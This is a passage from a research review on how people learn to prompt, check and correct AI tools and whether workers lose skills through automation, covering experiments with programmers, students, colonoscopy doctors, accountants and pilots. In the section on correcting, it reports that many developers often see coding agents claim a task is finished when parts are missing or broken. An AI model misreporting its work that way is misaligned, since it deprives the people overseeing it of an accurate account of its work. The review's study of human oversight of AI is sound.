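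Better prompts can also affect how much people learn from using AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering, a subject new to them. Students who used AI with a structured prompting framework scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a test without AI than students who had only lecture slides. Those who used AI without the framework scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher. This is one small trial, but it suggests that people don't necessarily discover how to use AI well on their own.

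*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) randomly assigned 388 employees of the retailer Gap to different training and ways of working with Microsoft's Copilot. The experiment lasted one day, so it can't show whether people keep any new habits when they return to their ordinary work.

People who receive no training still get some feedback, because the AI responds to a prompt within seconds or minutes, but that feedback can be hard to interpret. In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), people used an AI to build 3D environments and gradually picked up the system's own vocabulary for style, space and lighting. But when small changes to a prompt had no predictable effect, several people started rewriting the whole prompt each time, which made it harder to find out what had helped. When ChatGPT wasn't working, one of the recruiters would often "just try it again later".

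Some prompting skill may only make up for a clumsy tool. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), 128 people made pictures with AI. With an ordinary prompt box, frequent users of image generators rated their pictures as closer to what they intended than occasional users did (19.7 against 17.6, a difference that just missed statistical significance). When the system drew out the details people had in mind, both groups scored about 21.8. The occasional users caught up without learning to prompt, so prompting skill may lose value as tools improve.

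### Checking

People can learn how far to trust an AI if they find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from the review *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). That review had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But the typical study gave people one session of around 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers afterwards. Only ten of the 74 had a condition that gave people the right answer after each case.

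Berger and colleagues measured how much better or worse people with AI did than the better of the two alone, in standard deviations:

| | No feedback on outcomes | Feedback on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

In the bottom row, an explanation seems to do harm when people can't find out whether it was right, perhaps because a plausible reason makes a wrong answer more convincing. The cyborgs who let GPT-4 generate arguments for its wrong answers had the same problem.

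These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, and no study randomly varied whether people got feedback. The positive figures are also too uncertain to rule out zero. More direct evidence comes from three studies that recorded each decision, in which Berger and colleagues found that people learned over time to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. But learning that an AI is usually better than you is much easier than learning to spot the one answer in 200 that it gets wrong.

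People's skill in a field probably limits how much better they can get at checking AI's work through practice. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, people and AI together outperformed either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Appiah's experiment with birds and hotel reviews had the same pattern. If checking were a separate skill that applied to any subject, the results shouldn't depend so much on who was better at the task.

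Most jobs provide less feedback than the better experiments did. One senior recruiter said his team had used an AI-written scoring guide without reading it properly. They didn't notice that the seventh item didn't belong, and candidates ended up in the wrong order. That mistake came to light, but a recruiter who rejects an excellent candidate may never learn that it was a mistake, and the same is true of a doctor who wrongly skips a biopsy on an AI's advice.

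Repetition without feedback can even teach people to stop checking what the AI does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which argues for a feature that removes most of the tool's requests for permission, reports that users approve 97% of them and that reviewing them can become a matter of habit. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so people are usually right to approve them, which gives them more reason to click without reading. They may not notice this happening. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which programmers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall, and their behavior differed from their stated intentions.

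Some people do keep checking. One of the Dutch professionals always assumed the AI was wrong and checked every answer. That is sensible, but someone can do this for years and still miss the same kind of error each time if nobody points it out.

### Correcting

There is the least evidence on whether people get better at correcting AI, although many now spend a good part of the day doing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched their coding agents' output and intervened when necessary, and 41% said they often saw an agent report a task as finished when parts were missing or broken. Developers who had to correct agents' misunderstandings more often were also keener for agents to ask about ambiguous instructions. They may have learned from the corrections that their instructions were less clear than they had thought, or they may have been careful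 people who noticed more misunderstandings.

Programmers get unusually good feedback when they correct an AI. When Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the Bun port to reject long excuses, the problem went away within hours. A large set of tests could show whether the code still worked. A programmer can try a correction, see the result and try another the same afternoon. The Lowell weavers learned to mind more looms under similar conditions.

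A consultant who argues with an AI about which brand to invest in has no such test. If the AI changes its answer, the consultant may have corrected a mistake or introduced one. Even in software, tests can pass when a correction has hidden a problem without fixing its cause. None of these studies followed the same people long enough to find out whether they got better at recognizing when a correction had worked.

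## Do newcomers learn a field by working through AI?

Newcomers to a field can learn facts and ideas from an AI that explains them. They tend to learn less about how to do whatever the AI does for them, such as finding bugs. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that lasted about an hour, and some of the best-known experiments seem to contradict each other.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

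In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how people learn a new library (a collection of ready-made code) in the middle of a job, as junior programmers often have to. They recruited 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, as fast as they could. One task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. Everyone could search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

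People with AI got about half the marks, and people without it got about two-thirds. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.738 standard deviations, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.010). AI didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent several minutes writing their questions. It did help people finish, since everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which has no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

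The largest gap was on questions about debugging, a skill people need for checking AI-written code. The most likely reason is that people without AI ran into more errors, with a median of three compared to one for people with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning the ideas the quiz covered. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores, so the extra effort of copying apparently doesn't teach people much.

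Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the people with AI and found six patterns of use:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
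| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking the AI to check the code and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People chose how to use the AI, so this table is not a reliable guide to how others should use it. Someone who already half understood this kind of programming could ask a good question about concepts, while someone who was lost might paste in one error message after another and would probably have done badly on the quiz whatever they had asked. The 86% is the average of only two people. The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people who had no AI and took about as long, so if their way of working helped them, it mostly kept them from scoring lower than they would have without AI.

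The participants were new to Trio but not to programming, and more than half had been programming for at least seven years. So we can't learn much from their results about someone who has used AI since their first program.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks. A programmer who uses Trio for six months will meet the same ideas repeatedly, see programs fail in real use and have to answer colleagues' questions, which might close the gap. But Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, because people who use agents don't have to write a question about each piece of code. Someone could direct an agent for six months without learning that their program uses Trio. An hour-long study of a chat assistant can't show which effect is stronger.

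Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies suggest that some people will use AI when nobody is watching, even if they have been told not to. On the first platform the researchers tried, about a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite among undergraduates. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, they gave 211 students at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half the students could use ChatGPT. All the students then took a short multiple-choice test, and about a week later they returned to take a longer test and write a new essay, all without AI.

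On the immediate test, students without AI averaged 56.3%, and access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations). After a week, the gain was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), which is about half the original gain in percentage points and about three-quarters in standard deviations. The later gain is less certain (p = 0.068), but the students who had used AI also wrote slightly better essays that week, with similar uncertainty.

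Some of the immediate gain may be due to cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test, and leaving out everyone who admitted to it cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody seems to have broken the rules on the test a week later, so its result is more useful than its p-value suggests.

Students with AI studied as long as the others, but spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes think AI's explanations help students learn more from each minute of study, but that students have less reason to study if AI will also write the essay. In this experiment, the benefit of the explanations was larger on average.

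The balance seems to depend on the student. Among those who used ChatGPT, 61% had it work with them, mostly by explaining concepts; 27% also had it do some of the work; and 9% had it do the work for them. This last group handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but had no advantage when writing on their own a week later. The group included only about six students, and they too had chosen how to use the AI.

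Students who weren't allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the real effect. Those who were allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was close. So a newcomer who has never studied with AI may expect far too much from it.

### Practice problems without the practice

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The solutions were already loaded, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

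| Problems | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone without ever having AI | Difference in standard deviations | Problems skipped (AI group / other group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The true loss is probably smaller than the −0.45 estimate. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold by asking the AI for answers. This left more weak students in the AI group. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the loss was less than half as large.

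Part of the loss came from a lack of practice, since people without AI had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves and many of the people with AI hadn't. But Liu and colleagues are more concerned about the skipped problems. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so anyone who skipped a problem had given up on it. Liu and colleagues suggest that after people get answers in seconds, working something out themselves seems slower than it used to.

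If so, the harm could spread to tasks where people have never used AI, which would be worse than missing some practice with fractions. But everyone took the test within minutes of losing the AI, so people might have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing it, and been fine the next day. In the repeat of the fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was also small enough to be due to chance.

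People in that experiment also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. Asking for answers therefore seems to be what lowered scores.

The results for people who had the AI but didn't use it make that harder to believe. These 37 people solved 89% of the final problems, much better than the group without AI. Both groups had practised unaided, so the AI can't explain the difference. The 37 were probably keener or more able. People who ask for hints may likewise be keener or more able than people who ask for answers. All the groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three questions.

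### Why the results differ

The three studies differed in almost everything except the use of AI:

| | Shen and Tamkin | Contractor and Reyes | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Get code working as fast as possible | Learn about a topic and write an essay | Solve practice problems |
| Reward | A flat fee | A fee, plus lottery tickets for good test and essay scores | A flat fee |
| Most common use of AI | Asking for explanations | Asking for explanations | Asking for answers |
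| Test without AI | Concepts, reading code and debugging | Facts and concepts, then also an essay | More problems of the same kind |
| Effect of AI in standard deviations | −0.74 | +0.28, then +0.21 after a week | −0.20 to −0.45 |

The most important difference between these experiments is probably whether the AI could do the work that the test measured. A student can learn what gene editing is from a good explanation, even if the AI also writes some of the essay, but it is much harder to learn debugging without fixing any bugs. In the programming and fractions experiments, people could let the AI do the same task they later had to do alone. In the essay experiment, the AI mainly took over writing, which undergraduates have practised for years and which the multiple-choice tests didn't measure.

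The studies also differed in what happened to any time people saved. Contractor and Reyes fixed the length of the session and gave students little else to do, so those who saved time on writing could spend it reading. They point out that many students outside the laboratory probably use AI to finish sooner. They also cite a study of Chinese secondary school students in which AI users did as well in exams as everyone else if they spent as long on their homework. The loss from AI was concentrated among the students who finished fastest.

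New employees are often in a situation closer to that of Shen and Tamkin's programmers, because they have to get something working and their managers usually want it quickly.

The average result across experiments doesn't show whether newcomers, such as junior accountants, learn from using a standard chatbot to meet deadlines. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found that AI raised unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations. But many of those studies tested tutoring systems built to make students think, or compared AI with something other than ordinary study.

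### Newcomers at work

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-service agents who answered questions by chat for a large software company. The company gradually gave them an AI tool that read each conversation and suggested replies. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them. The tool raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains for the least skilled agents and none for the most skilled.

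After two months, new agents who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour. Those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. By itself, this shows only that the agents with the tool did better while it was on, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling it a learning curve.

But when the tool broke down and agents had to work without it, they still did better than they had before they got it. The improvement was greater for those who had used it longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. Those agents might have been quick learners anyway. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that working through AI always leaves people dependent on it.

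This differs from the fractions experiments, where people who took the AI's answers did worst. One likely reason is that a good reply to a customer can be reused. An agent who has seen a clear explanation of how to correct a payroll entry can give the same explanation next week, whereas the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next. The agents also had to decide whether a suggestion fitted the problem, and the customer usually let them know if it didn't.

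So the tool gave newcomers a steady supply of examples from experienced colleagues and quick feedback on how well each one worked. Newcomers would lose both if a company let the AI answer customers by itself.

People doing more technical work kept less of what AI had helped them do. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data science tasks outside their usual skills. Each consultant did two of three tasks: writing Python code to clean up two data sets, answering questions that tested their grasp of statistics, and predicting football results. A random half could use GPT-4 and had some training in prompting it. The others had training in using the kinds of websites that data scientists rely on.

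Consultants who used GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on the coding task than those who didn't, and 20 and 18 points higher on the other two tasks. Their coding scores came close to those of the company's own data scientists. All the consultants then answered five technical questions without AI, and those who had used GPT-4 did no better than the rest.

Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. The comparison fits the consultants' performance, but it is harsher about their learning than the results support. The five-question test was very rough, and one question only asked for the probability of three heads in a row. Neither group took a similar test beforehand, so we can't tell how much either had learned. The consultants who had used AI did no worse on the test than people who had just spent up to three hours on the same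 tasks without it. But struggling with tasks far beyond their ability may not have taught those people much either.

The consultants who had used GPT-4 also judged its abilities less accurately than those who hadn't. Wiles and colleagues showed both groups four problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve, and the users rated its chances of solving them 5 to 10 percentage points higher. They had just worked on tasks that GPT-4 couldn't solve by itself, but as newcomers to data science, they may have been unable to spot its mistakes.

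*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a longer experiment, in which Autor and colleagues followed practising patent lawyers for three months. AI improved the documents that lawyers drafted with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. Autor and colleagues think that AI helped some juniors learn faster, but did the tasks that others would have learned from. A law firm that looked only at the average might miss that some of its juniors were falling behind.

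### What shows up over months and years

Records from online platforms cover much longer periods, but they don't directly show who used AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines a mathematics platform where students study problems and later take tests on what they remember. It compares problems that AI can easily solve with problems that it can't. Fan reports that the data cover 3.2 million interactions, and that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time studying the problems AI could solve.

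On the later tests, students also got worse at those problems when they were supervised, but their odds of a correct answer rose by 85% when they were not. A change in the students or the teaching should have moved both sets of results in the same direction. The simplest explanation is that many students were using AI both to study and to take the unsupervised tests. Anyone judging newcomers by their unsupervised work would have concluded that they were learning more than before.

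Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see whether they used AI, so he looked for habits that AI use would probably produce, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, most users who showed more of these habits improved more slowly. The effect was small: showing one standard deviation more of these habits was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

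But among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, these habits had no clear link with slower improvement. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached a major university contest, people whose practice had shifted further towards these habits were on teams that did better, although the result is borderline (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, filter out people who use it to avoid practising, leaving those who use it to practise.

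Or some of these people may not have been using AI much, and solved problems at the first attempt because they had become better programmers. This could easily explain the result for the elite contestants. It is less convincing for the ordinary users, because their ratings rose more slowly just as they seemed to be finding the problems easier.

Too little research has measured retention over weeks. In one trial that Fan cites, 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had been free to use a chatbot while studying scored 11 percentage points below those who had studied in the traditional way. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had used a chatbot for up to 35 minutes were still slightly ahead after a week. The two trials differed in more than the delay, so they don't show that a gain at one week usually becomes a loss by the sixth.

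### Which uses of AI leave something behind

The clearest evidence that the kind of help matters comes from a mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools, with about a thousand students. Because chance decided which version of GPT-4 each student got, differences in ability or motivation are an unlikely explanation for the results. Fan gives the figures:

| Help during practice | Practice results compared with no AI | Exam results without AI |
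|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat with GPT-4 | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT-4 set up to give hints instead of solutions | 127% better | No detectable difference |

Students who got hints avoided the loss, but they don't seem to have learned more than students who had no AI. The same is true of the programmers who asked only about concepts and the people who asked for hints with fractions. Using AI this way could still be worthwhile for someone with a job to do if it also makes the work better or faster.

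Contractor and Reyes list six experiments, including this one, that gave everyone the same AI and steered some people towards ways of using it that might teach them more. In four of the six, this raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of those four required students to take notes. That comes fairly close to the experiment Fan wanted, in which random assignment determines how much of the thinking people do.

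In one of the other two experiments, a tutoring system designed to support learning did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores didn't improve, perhaps because they didn't start thinking harder.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when people ask for help. They gave 124 people puzzles that involved using clues to put six objects in order. People first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, about two-thirds of them could take a small penalty to see where one object belonged. Then everyone worked alone again. Nearly everyone improved.

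People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help tended to improve more, although the link was weak. Wu and colleagues estimate that a person who worked alone for one more of the 20 minutes would later be about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster. The number of times people asked for help didn't predict how much they improved.

Because the penalties were assigned at random, the results give some evidence about cause and effect. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 where the penalty for using help was high and by 1.32 where it was low. This is the order you would expect if easy help gets in the way of learning, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

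If the link with working alone is real, newcomers should try a problem before they ask AI about it, and could then ask as often as they liked. Employers could easily encourage this, for example by having a junior analyst write down the result they expect from a calculation before they ask an AI to run it.

The largest benefit comes from a trial in which people did the task themselves while an AI assessed their attempts and gave advice. Fan describes how 968 people practised communicating with empathy this way and improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. Chess players have trained in a similar way for decades, choosing their own moves against a computer that may be far stronger than they are. According to research that Yao cites, this training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gains going to weaker players.

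AI-mediated work usually reverses these roles, so the AI makes the attempt and the newcomer judges it. carlolc argued that people could also learn by judging, as long as someone corrected their mistakes. None of these experiments trained newcomers this way. The customer support agents came closest, because they judged one suggestion after another and often heard from the customer within minutes if they had chosen badly.

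## Do experienced workers keep the skills needed to check AI?

Experienced workers keep some of the skills needed to check AI but can lose others, and the loss seems worst when they stop doing a task altogether. Bainbridge's argument and Anthropic's "paradox of supervision" predict this kind of loss. The best-known evidence for it comes from Polish doctors and is weaker than it first looks. Later studies in Norway and Japan didn't find the same loss.

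Most of this research measures how well people work without the AI, which is not quite the same as how well they check its output.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

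Towards the end of 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. For a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses the clinics' records to examine how the doctors did on the days without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for an average of 27.6 years.

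| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before it arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

The main result is that the share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0089). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

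The last row shows that with the software on, the doctors found adenomas slightly less often than before they ever used it, although the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have got worse, with the software making up for about half of the loss. Or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate whether the software was on or off. In that case, the doctors may have lost no skill. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because it randomised use of the software only after it was introduced, so the comparison with the earlier period wasn't randomised.

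There are several reasons to take the second explanation seriously:

- **Different patients.** The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the fall about as large. But the records gave no reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients, so the groups may have differed in ways that nobody could adjust for.
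- **More of them.** The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free appointments for people on their waiting lists. The doctors may have been no busier overall, since they were no longer doing the screening, but they were probably seeing a different mix of people.
- **An unusually good start.** The clinics with the highest rates fell the most, which often happens when a high rate was partly luck. This can't be the whole explanation, because luck should also have lifted the clinics that started low, and the rate fell at all four.
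- **Missing information.** Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, so we can't tell whether they had started to rush.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the doctors found just as many advanced adenomas as before, which they think is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems too strong. The doctors found around 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, so few that only a large change would be detectable. A doctor who was paying less attention would also probably miss small growths first.

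Even if the fall was real, the doctors had probably not forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They had done thousands of colonoscopies in their careers. The study included only about 39 with AI per doctor, and nearly half of the colonoscopies in it were still done without AI. The earlier formula for fading skill describes a slow decline from lack of practice, so it doesn't fit this case very well.

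A change in attention fits better. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when the software was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected help from a computer. Such a change would make doctors worse at checking AI, since a doctor who waits for the software to mark something won't find the growths it misses. But people can probably recover their attention faster than relearn a subject.

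Other doctors interpreted the result more favourably. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish accepting a wrong suggestion in the moment from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on checking that the camera has seen behind every fold. They think this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. That may be right in principle, but they also say the Polish study shows reallocation already happening. The study shows only the loss, because the researchers didn't measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else.

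In a reply printed with the letters, three of the study's authors agreed that the study was meant to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions. They asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, one of those three authors, also worked on the main follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It tracked 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Together they did 5,013 colonoscopies. The measure was slightly different, because Norway's national registry records whether the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, adenoma or not.

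| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The six experienced doctors were about as good at finding polyps after using AI as before. After allowing for differences between doctors, the researchers put the odds of finding a polyp at 0.93 times what they had been, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The fall in Poland corresponds to 0.69, which is below that range, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely among these doctors.

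The Polish result may still be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested people after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The loss might be a temporary effect of switching between working with and without AI. The Norwegian count also left out the smallest growths, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. And AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegians, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

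The less experienced doctors got better with AI and appeared to keep some of the gain. But the mix of patients had also changed, and after adjusting for this, Pedersen and colleagues found no real difference between the first phase and the last. These doctors took about two years to complete the study, so ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

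A Japanese hospital provides a closer comparison with Poland because it performed colonoscopies with and without AI during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes how the hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived even seemed to improve in those rooms. The difference in timing that Pedersen and colleagues describe can't explain why this result differs from the Polish one, but the length of the study might, since doctors can learn a lot in three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

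Based on the three studies, ordinary use of this software seems unlikely to cause a permanent loss of skill, at least over a year or two. A temporary loss of attention remains plausible. None of the studies measured how often doctors caught growths that the software missed while it was running, which a test of their ability to check it would need to do.

### Whether patients do better

As Appiah argued, patients may be better off with AI even if doctors get worse at working without it. This is most likely where the software is nearly always on.

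The best evidence comes from hospitals for American military veterans. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) compared 42 randomly selected sites that received detection devices with 97 that didn't, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

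This comparison avoids a problem that Budzyń and colleagues raise about earlier trials. If AI makes doctors worse on days without it, comparing those days with days when they use it will make AI look better than it is. In Poland, doctors using AI did 2.9 percentage points better than on days without it, but 3.1 points worse than in the months before it arrived. The American control sites had not received the devices, so their doctors had much less chance to become dependent on them. The 54.9% should already reflect any harm the devices did to doctors' own skill.

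Finding more adenomas doesn't necessarily prevent more cancers. Many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from it. Doctors using AI also remove more harmless polyps.

Half of the American doctors who answered a survey said the devices produced too many false alarms. Those alarms give doctors regular practice in overruling the software, but not in spotting what it misses, which is the mistake that could harm a patient most.

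A hospital could reasonably conclude from all this that the software is worth having and still want its doctors to be good without it.

### Accountants who stopped doing the work

The Polish doctors used AI on some days for three months, whereas the accountants at a Finnish firm handed over a whole task for years. The accountants' case is much more clearly a loss of skill.

The task was tracking what a company's machines, buildings and vehicles are worth as they age. This is difficult in Finland because the accounts and the tax return follow different rules. A company that buys a machine for €100,000 might write off €10,000 in its accounts in the first year but deduct €25,000 for tax. Someone has to record the €15,000 difference and track it every year afterwards, and do this for every machine. If nobody does, the books gradually stop matching and it becomes very hard to work out why.

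The firm bought software that did all of this. The software followed fixed rules, so it was not AI in today's sense, but it did the part of the job that required judgement about tax law. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues say in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) that the firm used it for over a decade, but their fuller account, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), dates its use from 2008 to 2015. In 2015, managers who didn't realise how much the accountants depended on the software replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked these functions.

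The accountants now had to calculate depreciation in Excel, and several had forgotten how or had never known. More seriously, they didn't know what the old software had been doing. Nobody recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, because nobody remembered that it was a step. They discovered the missing step when balance sheets stopped matching and the tax agency and clients began asking questions. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that made the old software. When the head of the unit asked one accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

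This matters for checking AI because people can't notice a missing step unless they know it should be there, whereas they can often spot a wrong number by looking at it.

The accountants had stopped checking long before they lost the software. They were legally responsible for the reports but submitted them without examining them, and at least one pasted the software's suggested explanations into replies to the tax agency. Their team leader said that if the software showed how to report something, they wouldn't question it. They rarely opened the feature that explained the software's calculations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think that just having this feature available made people more comfortable relying on the software.

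The software almost never made a mistake, and the accountants spent the hours they saved on other useful work. But if it had been wrong in one report out of 200, they would probably have sent that report to the tax agency with the rest.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed people but didn't test them. For the 2018 paper, the firm could identify only three people who had worked with both the old and new systems, and one of them had never done the task by hand, so hers was a case of never-skilling. The later paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, but only a few of them had done much of this work. The case is still convincing because the mistakes were real and people outside the firm noticed them.

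### Pilots without a map

Airline pilots can help show which skills last. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports on 16 pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. According to Inside Science, the researchers sometimes turned off the autopilot, so the pilots flew by hand but still followed the computer's instructions. Sometimes they turned off those instructions too. At other times they turned off everything, and the pilots had to remember where they were and work out where to go.

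The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even though automation normally did much of this for them. They had much more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, and Margondai and colleagues add diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

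According to a set of slides from NASA, where Casner worked, hand-eye skills generally last if someone once learned them well, but recalling procedures and reasoning through steps need regular practice.

The experiment included only sixteen pilots and compared their performance under different levels of automation. It didn't track how their skills had changed over the years, so some of them might always have been poor at navigating without a map. But research in the 1970s had found a similar pattern in pilots who took breaks from flying. They kept most of their motor skills but within months lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of their position. Other research cited in the Polish study found that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills too.

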